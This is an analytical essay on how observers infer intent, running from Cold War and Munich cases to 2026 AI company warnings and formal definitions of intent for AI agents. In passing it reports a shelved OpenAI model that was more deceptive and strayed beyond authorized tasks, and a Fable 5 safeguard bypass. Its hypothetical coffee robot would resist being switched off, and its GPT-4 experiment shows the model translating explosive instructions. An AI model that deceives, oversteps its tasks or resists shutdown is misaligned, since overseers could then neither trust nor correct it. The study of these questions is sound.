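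The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar tendency among governments in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that leaders tend to see other states as more centralized and coordinated than they are, and so to mistake accidents, quarrels between ministries and the independent actions of local commanders for parts of a plan. Leaders see the confusion inside their own government, but they see only what other governments end up doing.

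Jervis also thought that leaders overrate their own place in other people's plans. When a rival does what they want, they credit their own influence. When a rival's action hurts them, they tend to assume the harm was intended, and overlook the possibility that the rival was acting for unrelated reasons or reacting to what they had done. Heuer, who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, warned intelligence analysts about both tendencies.

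Jervis drew on psychological experiments and cases from diplomatic history. The cases show that governments do make these mistakes, but not how often, or whether they are more common than the opposite mistakes. Still, his explanation applies easily to companies. If a refinery closes the week a heating charity launches its winter appeal, the charity may feel targeted even though nobody at the fuel company had heard of the appeal.

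### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to find out which evidence governments relied on. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term.

She found that leaders gave great weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from private meetings, and to whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from the rival's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count. So while Reagan was warming to Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, American intelligence agencies still focused mainly on the Soviet arsenal.

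Theorists of costly signals would expect both groups to concentrate on actions that an insincere rival would be unwilling to take. Leaders did respond to a rival's actions, but not consistently. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took Soviet involvement in the Horn of Africa as a sign of expansionist aims, but the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not.

Three cases involving two Western governments cannot show how every organization reads its rivals, but they are a reason to ask how an observer reached a conclusion about intent. A journalist who has had dinner with a chief executive and an analyst who has only counted the company's refineries may both be confident without having looked at what the company gave up.

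### RYaN and Able Archer

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint programme to detect the preparations in time, called RYaN from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a surprise attack, because Germany's invasion in June 1941 had caught their army unprepared.

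Much of what outsiders know about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. In February 1983, Moscow sent the London station a list of things to watch. They included lights burning late in government buildings, the movements of officials' cars, and the amount of blood being bought from donors and the price paid for it. (British donors give blood for nothing.)

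Lights stay on late in ministries for many reasons, including budget work and cleaning, so the KGB would have needed to know how often this happened in ordinary weeks to learn anything from it. The KGB's reporting system made the evidence even less reliable. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Because the reports all had the same cause, a dozen of them would have been little better evidence than one.

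From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The exercise also used procedures and message formats that were new to Soviet listeners.

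Gordievsky reported that Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its stations in Western Europe, wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The exercise ended on schedule.

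Soviet analysts could not have learned much about NATO's intentions from the exercise itself, because a real attack might have begun with something that looked just like it. Before Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, the telling sign had been the Soviet evacuation of advisers' families. NATO evacuated no families from West Germany in November 1983, which was better evidence of its intentions than the number of lit windows in government buildings.

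Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who campaigned for years to get that report released, also thinks the danger was real. But Mark Kramer found no sign in the Politburo's records that Soviet leaders discussed the exercise at the time. Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that RYaN was not yet a working warning system and that senior officials did not expect an attack.

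There seems to be good evidence that some Soviet forces took unusual precautions, but only weak evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a first strike. Panic could explain the armed aircraft, but so could the ordinary caution of an army watching its enemy rehearse a nuclear war.

In May 1984, American analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and talked of one mainly to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements abroad. The talk probably had those effects, and some Soviet officials surely welcomed them, but frightened leaders would have talked about war too. Reagan had suspected that the fear was genuine. He wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody there intended to attack.

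### Munich and the cost of charity

Observers can also be too charitable. In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. He said that he wanted only to unite Germans and that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. The region also contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications against Germany, so an obvious side effect of losing it would be to leave the rest of the country almost defenceless.

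In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to meet Hitler. He wrote to his sister afterwards that, despite the ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, he had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Yarhi-Milo found that leaders overvalue this sort of vivid personal evidence. Chamberlain's impression was almost worthless as evidence, because a liar would also have tried to seem reliable. Hitler had already declared his unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia in a military directive that May, and leaving the country defenceless was one of his means of doing so.

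No one could have inferred this from the demand alone, since a nationalist who wanted only the German speakers would have asked for the same territory. But better evidence came before the Munich agreement. A week after the first meeting, Chamberlain returned with British, French and Czechoslovak consent to hand the region over. Hitler should have been pleased if that was all he wanted, but he said it was no longer enough. He demanded that German troops occupy the area almost at once, and pressed Polish and Hungarian claims to other parts of the country. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, came to oppose accepting the new terms.

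Chamberlain went to Munich anyway and agreed to a slightly slower occupation. Historians dispute how far he trusted Hitler and how far he was buying time to rearm, so the agreement is only partial evidence that he misread Hitler. In March 1939, German troops marched into Prague, which a wish to unite Germans could not explain. By the end of the month, Chamberlain had promised to defend Poland.

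## AI companies' announcements and the motives read into them

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly told the public that their own AI models were dangerous. The warnings drew attention to the companies as they prepared to list their shares on the stock market, and many critics concluded that the companies had issued them for that purpose. Nobody outside the companies can yet check what their executives wrote to each other, as historians can check what Chamberlain made of Hitler by reading his archived letters.

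### Anthropic withholds a model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had already found thousands of serious ones. One, a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such models to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted the people who maintain important software to fix what they could first.

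Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. On 2 June, it extended the programme to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

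OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI promoted GPT-2's ability to write plausible text while withholding the model because people might use it to produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November. The article says Anthropic's caution may be justified, but describes "elements of a publicity stunt" in both cases.

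The headlines about GPT-2 showed that calling a model too dangerous to release gets attention, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was working at OpenAI at the time, so it is hard to believe that Anthropic was surprised by the coverage. But a company worried only about hackers would have remembered GPT-2 just as well as one that wanted publicity, so the precedent does little to show which motive Anthropic had.

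Even on the most innocent account, Anthropic intended some of the attention its warning drew. It wanted software maintainers to hurry and governments to prepare, and a warning works only if people hear it. That attention was a means to its stated goal, not a side effect. The dispute is about whether Anthropic also acted to win customers or raise its value before selling shares.

### Danger, marketing or scarce computers

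Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, pointed out in The Observer that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. A count of thousands of flaws is hard to interpret without those rates, or without knowing how many flaws an older tool would have found for the same money.

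Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims about their own models. He thought some early independent tests made Mythos look like Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks.

Other independent tests were more favourable to Anthropic's account. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test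 did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gain in *finding* flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but much of the increase could have come from extra searching paid for by $100 million of free use.

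Epoch AI also described a test of Mythos Preview on curl, which is heavily audited and whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This partly supports Khlaaf's complaint, because the comparison she asked for made the model look much less remarkable. But Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview generally produced fewer false alarms than earlier models, and concluded that its abilities weren't just "hype".

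These results make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger. But they hardly affect the suspicion that it used a real danger to promote itself, because an alarmingly capable model also makes better advertising material.

A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to sell the model to everyone. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost partners $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million of output. A similar model that Anthropic sold to the public in June cost $10 and $50. If prices follow running costs, Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and safety would have been a more flattering reason to limit access. But prices also depend on what customers will pay, so the higher price is weak evidence of a capacity shortage.

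Anthropic released that later model, Fable 5, on 9 June, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). An Anthropic manager explained that the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. If someone asked for help in a high-risk area such as hacking or biology, Fable 5 would usually pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic had announced in April that it hoped to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the release matched what it had told people to expect, though a sceptic could also see it as the last stage of a sales campaign.

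The table compares how likely each event was if a single explanation were the whole truth. The entries are rough judgements.

| What happened | Danger | Marketing | Scarce computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests found a large jump in some skills | Very likely | Likely, because a strong model is easier to promote | Likely, because strong models often cost more to run |
| Access went to organizations that maintain critical software | Very likely | Likely, because many were also big potential customers | Less likely than selling to the highest bidders |
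| Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| It sold a similar model nine weeks later | Likely if the safeguards had improved | Very likely | Likely if it had more computers or a cheaper model |
| The new model refused risky security requests | Very likely | Less likely, because refusals annoy customers | Unlikely |

The refusals are the most informative evidence. A company that was only short of computers had no reason to single out security questions, and rerouting saved little because at least 95% of sessions still ran entirely on Fable 5. Marketing explains the refusals only with further assumptions. For example, Anthropic might have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a customer using its model in an attack, but that presupposes that the model was dangerous.

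Anthropic's defenders often argue that withholding the model was expensive. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said that the model could push Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gave no source for this figure and never considered that Anthropic might be building excitement about a model that wasn't ready to sell. Wiblin later said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated the model's hacking skills. The doubt about what the restriction cost Anthropic is reasonable, because if Anthropic could not have served more customers in April, restricting access cost it very little and was not a costly signal.

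The decision to restrict the model has a good safety explanation, but the decision to announce it so loudly is harder to assess. Anthropic could not have kept the model secret, because Fortune had already reported its existence in March after a data leak. But Anthropic could have waited for outside testers to publish first. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so their repairs did not depend on the publicity. Waiting would have given smaller software projects less warning. An executive who cared about the listing would probably have rejected the delay, but one who cared only about security might have rejected it too.

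### The September warnings

In early September, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of some other large AI companies soon supported a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave similar warnings.

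Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential paperwork to list their shares.

In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke asked what the two companies had to gain. She suggested the answer might involve the coming midterm elections and the money they and their investors could make from the listings. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies appeared to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of extinction was more comfortable for the industry than talk of surveillance or military uses. Anthropic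 replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Most of this evidence concerns what the companies stood to gain, but any company about to sell shares stands to gain from publicity. The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of planning. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. If so, the same progress that frightened researchers would also have made investors eager, and the warnings and the listings would have coincided even if no one had planned it.

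### Can a sincere warning be a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI can also help sell it. He says the risks may be real, and so may the rewards of a trillion-dollar listing. In his view, companies this valuable need to be selling something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Customers who believe AI could do that will assume it can also handle everyday tasks such as answering their emails.

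A warning might plausibly affect customers this way, but Serazio offers no figures showing that it does. Some of his own research points the other way. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold software, we might expect more advertisers to use it. At least one did. In July, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) described an Anthropic commercial about asking "hard questions" that alluded to this danger. The commercial is better evidence of a promotional purpose than any essay, since commercials are made to promote. But we can learn more from it about how Anthropic's marketers used the theme than about why Amodei wrote the essay two months later.

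Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and does not claim to know anyone's motives. Even if he is right about the warnings' effect, it could still be a side effect.

In August, Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main reason people disliked AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He blamed a much older distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry, and rejected the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive message. His comments show that he considered public opinion when deciding what to say, but not whether he hoped to win people's trust for the sake of safety, sales or both.

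### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

Scott Alexander, who also attacked Beer's slogan, thinks the cynical explanations are clearly false and gives three arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

Alexander begins with experts who don't work for the big AI companies and are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies to sound the alarm, such as Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

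This is good evidence that an intelligent, well-informed person can believe the warnings without being paid to. It makes the executives' sincerity more plausible, but they may also profit from giving the warnings, while most others who believe them do not.

Alexander also argues that the executives were worried long before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they would cooperate. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

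Early sincerity is strong evidence against the theory that the executives don't believe what they say, but it does little to rule out that they also have a commercial purpose. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an observer starts with the probabilities in the second column, and that half of executives who sincerely believe in the danger would have left a record of expressing that belief a decade earlier, compared with only one in twenty of those who don't believe in it.

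| Why the executive warns now | Before seeing the old record | Chance of such a record | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it, with no commercial purpose | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| Believes it, and also wants the commercial gain | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Doesn't believe it, and wants the gain | 30% | 5% | 4% |

The probability that the executive believes the warning rises from 70% to 96%. But the probability that they have a commercial purpose only falls from 70% to 59%, because the old record is equally likely for believers with and without a commercial purpose. An executive's motives can also change. In 2013, for example, Amodei had no company for investors to buy shares in.

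Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The argument has some merit, since telling people that a product might kill them could frighten customers and invite regulation, and President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax meant to help China. Techdirt recounts that the Trump administration had already put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in June, within days of their release, after someone found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had to shut off access to both. By October, it was again offering its most capable models to approved security professionals.

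But executives sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a company can benefit from a warning without plotting to. It could give a sincere warning and still time or word it to suit investors. The Associated Press reported that both companies saw Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work. Accusing a company of using events this way is a much smaller charge than the one Alexander rebuts, and his arguments do little to refute it.

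### Which effects could the companies foresee?

Critics usually mention four effects beyond publicity. The table estimates how confidently a well-informed executive would have expected each one.

| Effect | Restricting Mythos Preview | The September warnings |
|---|---|---|
| More sales | Probable in the long run, after losing some at first | Possible, though some customers might take fright |
| More investment | Probable | Possible, though investors might dislike a slowdown |
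| Rules that burden rivals | Possible | Possible, but the rules would also bind both companies |
| Rivals speeding up | Probable, since they learned what a model could do | Possible, if they expected others to slow down |

None of these was practically certain. Both companies were openly asking for rules in September, so rules in general were part of their goal, and only the extra burden on rivals could be a side effect.

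If the companies wanted that burden, they should prefer rules that weigh most heavily on smaller competitors. The record is mixed and mostly concerns Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* notes that the company did not support SB 53, a California AI safety bill, until it exempted all but the biggest AI developers, which made the bill easier on small rivals. In July, Anthropic was the only big closed-model company not to sign a letter in a dispute over open models, which anyone can download; OpenAI and Google both signed (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open models and thought barring American companies from using Chinese ones would achieve little, although such a ban might well have sent customers to Anthropic. He did want tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments, which would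 hold back Chinese competitors but also have an obvious security rationale.

In another essay, written after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Amodei argued for regulation and called the model perhaps "the most emblematic example" of AI's power and risks. This is weak evidence that Anthropic restricted the model to help make the case for regulation, because anyone who wanted regulation would have cited the most striking recent example.

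The last row of the table is awkward for both companies, because neither says it wants rivals to speed up. Anthropic told every other developer that such skills were within reach when it announced what Mythos Preview could do. Nobody accuses it of wanting this, although it was about as foreseeable as the extra investment. People seem to pick the foreseeable effect that fits their suspicions and ignore the others.

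### Actions that cost something

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

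Cancelling a release while preparing to list shares is probably a moderately costly signal that OpenAI takes its own warnings seriously. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker that cared only about money would do that too, because lawsuits are expensive. Businesses are also unlikely to pay for an AI model that exceeds its instructions and lies about what it has done. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

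OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic had sold a model comparable to Mythos Preview nine weeks after withholding it. Each company gave up something for a month or two and then sold a model it considered safer. Anyone who treats one delay as proof of good faith, or as a stunt, should treat the other the same way. OpenAI's pause in training might be a stronger signal than either delay, but how much the company gave up depends on how long the pause lasted and whether it was short of computers anyway.

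Critics of Anthropic can point to its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development if its safety measures fell behind. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The change weakens the commitments as a signal, because Fearon's hands-tying signals work only if the sender would be penalized for breaking the commitment, and Anthropic carried on doing business after backing out.

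Anthropic's motives for the change are less clear. Amodei has argued that if careful companies stop building AI, authoritarian powers may build it first. Someone who believes this could sincerely think a unilateral pause useless and a coordinated slowdown essential, and would drop the first in February and call for the second in September. Someone who wanted to keep growing and thought a coordinated slowdown would never happen would do the same. The two would behave differently if rivals offered a slowdown that outsiders could verify. OpenAI has told reporters it discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and the same test applies to all three.

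On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were enthusiasts for faster AI development. The organizers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

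The statement shows that people who disagree about much else distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. Most signers had seen the same public record as everyone else, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent observations. The charge also applies in large part to OpenAI, which warned about advanced AI while releasing more powerful models. Signers may have singled out Anthropic because it had emphasized its safety more. That would be a fair reason to criticize it for hypocrisy, but not to assume that its intentions were worse.

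### What each view concludes

People who distinguish foreseeing a side effect from intending it would say that both companies intended to attract attention, because their warnings could not have worked without it. They would not conclude that either company was trying to raise sales or its share price unless there were signs that this gain shaped its plans, such as an executive moving an announcement to suit the listing or looking for a new alarming story when interest faded. The closest public evidence of this kind is the July commercial, which concerns one company's advertising.

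If effects foreseen as certain count as intended, the result is much the same, because only publicity was close to certain. The gains in sales and investment were not certain enough to meet the threshold in *Woollin*. Bentham and Sidgwick would also count as intended any of these gains that the executives thought probable.

On the evidential view, the two companies' leaders very likely believe that AI is dangerous, and the danger of Mythos Preview's hacking skills was a real reason to restrict it. It remains unclear whether either company also sought commercial advantage, because most of the public evidence would look much the same either way. An observer who began by thinking this fairly likely, because companies usually want to make money, has no strong reason to change their mind but shouldn't feel sure.

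A follower of Beer would set aside what the executives say and describe the pattern. Both companies warn about powerful models, sometimes hold one back for a while, and then release stronger ones. This description is accurate and worth remembering when either company promises to slow down. But the pattern fits both a company that wants to race and one that wants to slow down but won't do so alone, just as a cancer hospital may keep losing patients it is trying to save.

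Observers who judge only conduct can reach firmer conclusions. Anthropic's claims about exploiting flaws held up well, but its announcement lacked the comparisons needed to judge its claims about finding them. Restricting the model was reasonable, since Epoch AI expected that after a wide release, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a surge in successful attacks. Whether the September proposals for independent testing are good policy doesn't depend on whether a company profits from proposing them. And if warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI in weapons, as Shoker complains, that is a problem whatever the speakers intended.

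Motive still matters when outsiders cannot check a claim. Both companies test their own models before anyone else sees them, so the public has to decide how much to believe the next announcement that a model is too dangerous to release, or safe enough.

### Disclosures that would change the answer

Anthropic's forecasts of computing capacity from March and April would be the most useful evidence of why it restricted Mythos Preview. If they showed that Anthropic could have served the model widely, it gave up a lot by restricting access, and its safety explanation would be much stronger. If Anthropic had no capacity to spare, it gave up little, and investigators would want to know whether anyone had proposed rationing the model before the security results came in. The same records from OpenAI would show how much it gave up by pausing training.

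Release criteria written in advance would be nearly as useful. If OpenAI had set its alignment standard before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra then met that standard, a safety explanation would fit well. If OpenAI instead relaxed the standard in November, the earlier decision would look more like a wish to appear careful. Anthropic could publish the standard its safeguards had to meet before it would sell Fable 5, and when they met it.

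Emails about timing would be the best evidence of the motives behind the September warnings. Drafts of the speeches and essays written before the companies had a listing timetable would suggest that the executives would have spoken anyway. A message asking to bring a warning forward because investors were wavering would show a commercial purpose, even if its sender sincerely feared the technology. Investor presentations would also be worth comparing with the public warnings, because a company that tells the United Nations its technology may escape human control but tells investors the risk is remote is misleading one of them.

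## Formal definitions of intent for AI agents

The executives of an AI company can want things, even if their motives are hard to discover. It is less clear whether an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, can want anything. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intent without assuming a humanlike mind. They describe an agent by its available options, the probabilities it assigns to the results of each option, and the utility, or numerical value, it places on each result.

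### Fixing the outcome in advance

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed that an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed, some other action would have served the agent at least as well. An agent already sure to get what it wanted has no further reason to do what it did. To apply this test, one assumes that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, rather than that it won't happen, as in the counterfactual test in ethics.

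Suppose a delivery robot can take the road or cross a garden, which is quicker but crushes the flowers. A fast delivery is worth 10 to the robot, a slow one is worth 6, and crushing the flowers is worth 0, so it crosses the garden. We can test what it intended by guaranteeing part of the result whichever route it takes, then checking whether the road becomes as good as the garden.

| What we guarantee | Garden | Road | Is the road now as good? |
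|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | No |
| A fast delivery | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Crushed flowers | 10 | 6 | No |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Yes, but the flowers make no difference |

So the robot intended the fast delivery but not the crushed flowers. The last row shows why the definition needs a minimality condition. Guaranteeing both outcomes makes the road as good a choice, so without the condition the crushed flowers would also count as intended. The condition counts a set of outcomes only if no smaller part of it would be enough to make the road as good, and the fast delivery alone is enough.

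In symbols, let *a* be the action the agent took, *R* the alternatives we compare it with, and *EU* the expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent intended to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to some set *S* such that

*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a′*, with *S* fixed as *a* would have left it) for at least one *a′* in *R*

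and no smaller part of *S* satisfies the same inequality. For the robot, *S* contains only the delivery time, and the inequality is 10 ≤ 10.

Testing sets of outcomes matters when an agent has several reasons to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, and he wants them both dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. If both deaths were certain, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both. The definition can also handle a fuel company that would have closed its refinery for either safe pipes or higher prices, a case where the simpler test failed.

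An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that occurs. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that an intended result be the best one the agent thought possible. They admit that this condition sometimes fits hoping better than intending, as when someone buys a lottery ticket hoping to win the top prize of $5 million.

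### Choosing the options and the description

Which effects count as intended can change with the alternatives in *R*. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with taking no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that paid the same but would have pleased his parents instead of impressing her, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. An investigator who leaves out an option can therefore change what the agent appears to have intended.

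Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how an investigator describes events. In one trolley case, a man's body stops the trolley. If the model lists the collision and the man's death as separate events, whoever diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If the model treats them as one event, that person intended the death. This is the problem of closeness, which Foot raised with her example of explorers and their dynamite. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". Their mathematics does not solve the problem, but anyone who uses it has to write down which description they chose.

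### The agent's beliefs and its means

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already used the agent's own probabilities, but their definition could imply that an agent intended something it had no power over. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that recommends videos and scores points when people watch them. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score. Because the earlier definition is based on the best outcome, it implies that the program intended people to "watch" only when they were asleep.

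Ward and colleagues instead fix an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference, according to the agent's own model of cause and effect. Under their definition, the program intends the viewing that its recommendations cause but does not intend anyone to fall asleep. They also discuss a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend to kill his uncle this way, because in his own model the pedestrian was somebody else.

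Their definition covers means as well as goals. A robot that fetches coffee may have to find beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It intends all of these steps, because if any of them were guaranteed, it could skip that step and still deliver the coffee. Suppose a fence surrounds the garden and the delivery robot knocks it down. The robot intended to break the fence, because if the fence were already down, it could drive in without hitting anything and do just as well. It did not intend to crush the flowers, because if they were already crushed, it still could not skip any step.

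### Trying the test on GPT-4

Observers can rarely look up an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent always makes the best choice, however the observer alters the situation, and passes up an alternative only when doing so is strictly better. The delivery robot shows why they need the last condition. Once a fast delivery is guaranteed, both routes are worth 10, and a robot that kept crossing the garden because the routes were equally good would seem never to have intended a fast delivery.

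The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 replied that they should call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change meant, by the test, that GPT-4's first reply was intended to get the user medical attention. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana, but not if the user mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first.

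In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, in which case GPT-4 had not intended to teach this. Or the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm, in which case GPT-4 may have intended it.

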